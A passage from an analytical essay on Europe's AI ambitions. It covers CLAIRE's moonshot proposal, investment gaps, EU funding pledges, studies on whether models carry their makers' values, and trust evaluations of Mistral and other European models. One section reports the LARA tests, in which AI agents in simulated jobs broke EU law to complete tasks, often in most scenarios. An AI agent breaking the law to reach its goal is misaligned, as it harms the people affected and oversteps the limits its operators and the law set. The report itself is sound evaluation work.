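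In a 2024 report on the early years, the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, found that the gap in AI investment between the United States and the EU had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020. The Commission had increased its own spending on AI research, but this had not attracted much more private money. Its coordination with the member states had had little effect because the Commission lacked the necessary powers and information. These findings support CLAIRE on both the amount of funding and the coordination.

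By 2023, the gap in private investment was large. According to Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report, private investors put $67.2 billion into AI in the United States that year, about $11 billion in the EU and the United Kingdom together, and $7.8 billion in China. In 2024 the American figure rose to $109.1 billion and the Chinese one to $9.3 billion. These totals cover investment in young companies, so they leave out much Chinese state funding and the largest American companies' spending on their own data centres.

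In 2023, private investors put about $56 billion more into American AI than into AI in the EU and Britain. The moonshot's annual budget would have covered about a third of the difference. CLAIRE was right that Europe invested too little, but it explained this by how governments and the Commission distribute research money, and even a perfectly focused public budget would have left most of the gap.

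The computing gap remains large. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, reported in September that Europe runs about 5% of the world's AI data centre capacity.

### Promises since 2025

European leaders have announced much larger sums since the statement. These sums overlap and are at very different stages, so adding them up would be misleading.

| Announcement | Headline figure | Position in December 2026 |
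|---|---|---|
| InvestAI (February 2025) | €200 billion | A target that depends mostly on private investors |
| AI gigafactories, part of InvestAI (bidding since July 2026) | €30 billion | €10 billion on offer from the EU, with about €1 billion committed when bidding opened |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund (November 2026) | €50 billion | A plan, for quantum computing as well as AI |
| 15% of world AI computing by 2030 (September 2026) | No sum | A recommendation from outside experts |

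When von der Leyen announced InvestAI, companies and investors were to provide €150 billion of its €200 billion. The gigafactories are its most concrete part, but by July 2026 only €1 billion had been committed to them, half a per cent of the announced total. Nobody has built one yet, so very little of the money can have been spent.

The equity fund is at an earlier stage. In *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*, Stanciuc (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Brussels was considering it as a way to rely less on American and Chinese technology. The fund would buy shares in companies, so it would help firms that want to grow but do little for CLAIRE's research groups. In *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, Gupta (2026) doubts that the money will arrive. He argues that the EU usually meets its targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market,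 and misses them when it relies on private investors, as this fund would.

The 15% target comes from a group that includes the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and Margrethe Vestager, who was responsible for the Commission's digital policy when it wrote the White Paper. Hoos and Irgens had presented CLAIRE's vision to Vestager in November 2019. She now says Europe's governments are not taking AI seriously. The group wants willing member states to form an alliance and use Europe's strengths in the supply chain, above all the chipmaking machines built by the Dutch company ASML.

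Europe would have to far more than triple its capacity to reach 15%, because the rest of the world is building too. If world capacity grew fivefold by 2030, Europe would need fifteen times its present capacity. The target is based on where the computers are, so an American company's data centre in Spain would count towards it while doing little to reduce the dependence that worried CLAIRE.

### Other explanations

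Many companies see the problem differently. The European AI Forum (EAIF, 2025), which represents AI businesses, argues that differing national tax regimes make private investors cautious, and it wants a common European framework for tax relief. Such a framework would address the largest part of the gap more directly than a research centre would. The forum agrees with CLAIRE about computing, saying that start-ups struggle with its cost and that access is limited and fragmented.

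Others blame regulation. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), industry groups cite estimates that complying with regulation may cost around €500 billion a year across the EU. They compare this with the €750–800 billion of extra annual investment that Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, considered necessary in his report on competitiveness. Both figures cover the whole economy, and the groups used them while lobbying for a lighter AI Act. According to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), the EU's own envoy for industrial AI has since asked for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment.

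The AI Act cannot explain how Europe fell behind, because it was not yet law when CLAIRE wrote its 2023 statement. Older rules, such as those on data protection, may have contributed, and the prospect of the Act may have discouraged some investors. The *Position Paper on the 2021 'Coordinated Plan on AI'* (2022) by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, lists both regulatory burdens and Brexit among the causes. When the UK left, the EU lost London and its 1,000 AI companies, which no change in research funding would have prevented.

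Energy has become more important as data centres have grown. Draghi found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which makes large computing centres in Europe more expensive to run, whoever owns them.

Another question is whether Europe should put so much of its money into generative AI, where American companies have the largest lead. Europe could spend billions catching up with today's models and still be behind when it finished, which is partly why EFAI is looking for something different. CLAIRE's founders might once have agreed, given their insistence on "all of AI". But in 2023 they wanted immediate funding for generative AI because Europe was already using it and had to buy it from others.

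## Is trustworthy AI a European advantage?

CLAIRE wanted European models for more than independence from foreign suppliers. It also argued that they would behave differently, and that the difference would help Europe compete. It never set this argument out in one place, but its vision document, its 2023 statement and the moonshot proposal add up to five claims:

1. AI systems carry the values of the people who make them.
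2. European values differ from American and Chinese ones, especially in health care, education and law enforcement.
3. Europe therefore needs systems of its own.
4. European developers can make those systems trustworthy.
5. Users will prefer them, which will make Europe competitive.

Unlike claims 1 to 4, which are about what Europe needs, claim 5 is about what will sell. Europe could need trustworthy AI and still have to subsidise it indefinitely, as it does many public services. A European company could also do well with models no more trustworthy than anyone else's. CLAIRE and euRobotics expected the moonshot to bring both "alignment with shared values" and "global competitiveness". Hoos and colleagues wrote in a web summary of their vision that other parts of the world also needed AI made in Europe.

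### Do models carry their makers' values?

The best evidence for this claim comes from a Ghent University study, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description was. The researchers didn't ask for opinions directly because the answers to such questions change with the wording. The ratings differed between models from different regions. For example, American models working in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians much more favourably than Chinese models working in Chinese did.

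The study provides less evidence about Europe, because it grouped American and European models together as Western. One exception was Teuken, a small German model whose developers wanted it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. Its answers in French and Spanish fell well outside the main group, on the progressive side. This suggests that developers can deliberately shift a model's values, though Teuken is only one model.

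Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, found that a model's country of origin had much less influence. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models a questionnaire on moral foundations such as loyalty and equality, and 19 questions from the World Values Survey on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. They then compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All the models answered more like Americans, although the Chinese government requires Chinese models to embed socialist values. On the World Values Survey questions, this American tilt was weaker in the Chinese models, but the difference was only a tenth the size of the tilt itself. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the models to answer as a Chinese person, reduced the tilt only slightly.

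The two results are compatible if developers intervene mostly on sensitive political subjects and the training text shapes the rest. Simply building a model in Europe would then do little to make its values European.

A Swiss study suggests the same. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find like-minded candidates, and compared the answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models clustered to the left of the parliamentary centre, and their country of origin made no measurable difference (p = 0.87). The only European models were French, so the study cannot rule out differences within Europe.

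Barmettler also had several leading models vote on 48 real referendums in Switzerland's four national languages. GPT-5.4, from the American company OpenAI, was consistent across the languages 98% of the time. The French company Mistral's model had the lowest consistency, at 50%, even though French is one of the four languages. In German, it voted no on 40 of the 48 proposals, whether they were progressive or conservative. It is hard to say that a model has stable European values if its votes change with the language.

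### How different are European values?

CLAIRE and euRobotics called European values in health care, education and law enforcement "markedly different" from those of the United States and China, but gave no examples. The difference from America looks modest in surveys of language models. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of five GPT models with national survey data, in which the models' values were close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, regardless of the country named in the prompt. An American model may therefore suit a Dutch user fairly well and a Romanian one less well, which complicates the idea of a single set of European values.

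Germany's federal printing company has tested models against the German constitution. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) used two methods to score 39 models on values such as freedom and equality. When another language model did the scoring, most scores were high for models from every region. The clearest regional difference was on freedom, where the median was 0.83 for European models and 0.67 for Chinese ones. The second method, a classifier trained for the purpose, put European models ahead on most values but ranked Mistral Large 3 last of the 39. No model clearly opposed the constitution's values under either method.

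Europe differs more clearly in its laws. For instance, the AI Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. But the ban also applies to American systems used in Europe, so it does not require Europe to build its own systems.

Control is a better reason for Europe to build its own systems. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, within days of its release in June 2026. The order was made under an export-control directive and cited national security. European customers would be exposed to decisions like this even if they agreed with the supplier on every moral question. The case for European systems therefore does not depend on the claims about values, and is probably stronger without them.

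### How European models score on trust

In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow turned the AI Act's requirements into technical tests. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) reports serious shortcomings in the 12 models they tried and in the available tests. Without agreed standards, the researchers could not say which models complied with the law. INSAIT later reported that small versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek did well at limiting toxic content but poorly on cybersecurity and bias.

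Newer evaluations allow a more direct comparison. For the AI Safety Index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from risk testing to whistleblower protection. Stanford University (2025) reported on an index that scores companies on how open they are about their models. Dalerci and colleagues scored the same 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation the AI Act requires.

A fourth evaluation, the Aithos Research Foundation's LARA, tests how AI agents behave in simulated jobs where completing the task may mean breaking the AI Act or EU data protection law. Digital Watch's *Aithos LARA reveals major AI compliance gaps under the EU AI Act* reports more than 3,000 tests on 12 models, and Newswav's *AI agents actively ignore EU law to achieve goals, study finds* reports the scores.

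| Source of the result | What it measures | European result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Company safety, 0 to 4.3 | Mistral 0.33, last of nine | Anthropic 2.66, the highest |
| Newswav, on LARA | Share of scenarios in which the agent obeyed EU law | Mistral below 12% | Claude Opus 4.7 54%, Moonshot AI 7% |
| Stanford University | Company transparency, 0 to 100 | Mistral 18 | Average 40 |
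| Dalerci and colleagues | Model documentation, 0 to 42 | Average 25.6 | American average 28.4, Chinese 25.6 |

Some of these results need qualifying. Mistral's transparency score fell from 55 to 18 in a year, but Stanford's researchers had changed the criteria, and the average also fell, from 58 to 40. The safety index gives heavy weight to catastrophic risks, which a company behind the leaders has less reason to plan for. That explains only part of Mistral's grade, because the company also failed on current harms, a category that includes standard safety tests and user privacy. Dalerci and colleagues warn that their regional samples are small and uneven.

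Even so, none of the four shows a European lead. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026) includes a preliminary ranking of models on human rights, support for democracy and the AI Act, and American models also hold the first six places there.

The best evidence that Europeans can do better is Apertus, an open model from a public research effort in Switzerland. Its developers designed it to comply with the AI Act, and its larger version scored 38 out of 42 for documentation, the highest of the 39 models. Its smaller version came second with 32. Without these two Swiss models, the European average would drop to about 24.3. The larger Apertus also statistically tied with the top model at answering questions in German, so its openness did not reduce its quality on that task.

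Apertus shows that a public laboratory can make a well-documented model. But documentation is only part of trustworthiness, and competing with the best models is harder. According to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the model of that name is the strongest fully open European system its developers tested, but the EuroLLM family still trails the best models with downloadable weights.

### Would buyers choose it?

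CFG's *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* argues on commercial grounds that companies and governments will not use AI widely until they can rely on it, and that a disaster could set the technology back as Chernobyl did nuclear power. This is plausible, but it would favour any reliable supplier. CFG recommends building an industry of independent evaluators, who could certify an American model as easily as a European one. It estimates that this industry could earn €80 billion a year worldwide by 2030, though the wider-market forecasts behind this figure range from €81 billion to €810 billion. If CFG is right, Europe could make money from trustworthiness without building the leading models.

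Other motives can also be mistaken for a preference for trustworthy AI. A hospital might want a system that rarely makes mistakes, which is a matter of trust. It might want patient records to stay in the country, but it could achieve that by running any downloadable model, even a Chinese one, on its own servers. Or it might fear that a foreign government could stop its supplier from serving it. A European developer would help with that, but so would a downloaded model from anywhere, because the hospital would keep its copy, though it would still need updates.

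Drawing on their work with German public bodies, Dalerci and colleagues report that media coverage and a preference for certain countries of origin often drive the choice of model. Some buyers assume, for example, that a German model must be better at German. This evidence comes from professional experience rather than a survey, but it suggests that being European can help a supplier and that these buyers are not checking whether a model is trustworthy. CLAIRE's argument needs evidence that customers will pay more, or accept a weaker model, for trustworthiness, and the moonshot proposal contains none.

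### Mistral's success

Mistral, based in Paris, is Europe's leading developer of large language models. In October 2026 it released the weights of Mistral Large 4, so anyone can download and run the model. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that the company trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. The training covered more than 160 languages, including every official language of the EU. The model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses about 50 billion of them at a time.

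That comes to just under six million chip-hours. The 100 million a year planned for EFAI would cover about 17 such runs. The comparison leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, but it suggests a serious European model no longer requires anything close to the moonshot's budget.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, just ahead of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 at 40%. It scored 79% on a test of finding and fixing security flaws, level with the best of its open rivals. Mistral's charts compare it only with other open models, which still trail the leading closed American models.

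Mistral has supplied a European alternative to foreign models four years before the moonshot's deadline and without its €100 billion, but on the evidence so far it has not supplied the trustworthy part. (The safety evaluations all predate Large 4, so it could turn out better than earlier models.)

Mistral's success seems to owe little to the human-centred programme. Its founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and the company promotes Large 4 for coding, cybersecurity, finance and manufacturing. Its announcement used the slogan "Built for Coders, Trusted by Defenders" and presented the model as a basis for "sovereign AI" that customers can adapt and host themselves. The model's support for European languages and the control it gives customers partly match CLAIRE's aims. Mistral also gave developers, security experts and governments about three weeks to test Large 4 before it released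 the weights. But Mistral mainly offers independence, which is the part of CLAIRE's case that doesn't rely on a difference in values.

On 15 October 2026 CERN announced a statement of intent with Mistral to develop a "Large Physics Model", trained on billions of simulated proton collisions. The model would help physicists reconstruct collisions, identify particles and notice unexpected signals, work that now takes a chain of specialised programs. CERN wants to share the results with the physics community. The announcement gives no budget. The laboratory that inspired CLAIRE's hub has thus turned to a private company for experience in training large models. A public AI centre might have provided that experience if Europe had built one.

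### "Ethics washing"

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger belonged to the expert group that wrote the EU's seven requirements. He attacked the guidelines in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* when they came out in April 2019. He argued that the term "trustworthy AI" makes no sense because only people can be trustworthy, and called it a marketing story that industry had invented for its future customers. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the social scoring of citizens, but the group softened them into "concerns". Metzinger called this "ethics washing", meaning that industry uses ethical debate to put off binding rules. He still considered the guidelines the best in the world.

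Binding rules did follow in the AI Act, which bans social scoring but excludes military AI altogether. Metzinger's complaint about marketing has held up better, and CLAIRE has never hidden its interest in a brand. A brand is harmless if the product lives up to it, but CLAIRE was promoting its brand before there was a product to test.

Other critics suspect that Europe talks about values to hide that it is behind in AI. The evaluations give them some support, since European models do worse on both trustworthiness and capability. Europe's AI leaders now talk mostly about falling behind. In Euronews' *Europe cannot 'sleep through the AI revolution'* (2026), LeCun, Aghion and the heads of ElevenLabs and Lovable call on the EU to reserve money for AI in its 2028–2034 budget.

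American companies make these promises too. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as has Mistral. Several American companies have published detailed safety frameworks, while the Future of Life Institute is still urging Mistral to publish a full one.

CLAIRE's defenders can reply that companies' safety promises are fragile. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A public laboratory would find such a pledge easier to keep because it has no investors to satisfy. But it would face pressure from governments, which also want quick results and, in some cases, better surveillance tools. Its restraint would also protect few people if its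 models were much weaker than commercial ones.

CLAIRE's case for research is harder to dispute. The best agent in the LARA tests obeys EU law in only 54% of scenarios, so every developer needs better methods, and European universities are well placed to work on them. But academics publish what they find, so a method from Leiden or Saarbrücken would soon be available to companies in California. Europeans would get safer AI regardless of where the seller was based.
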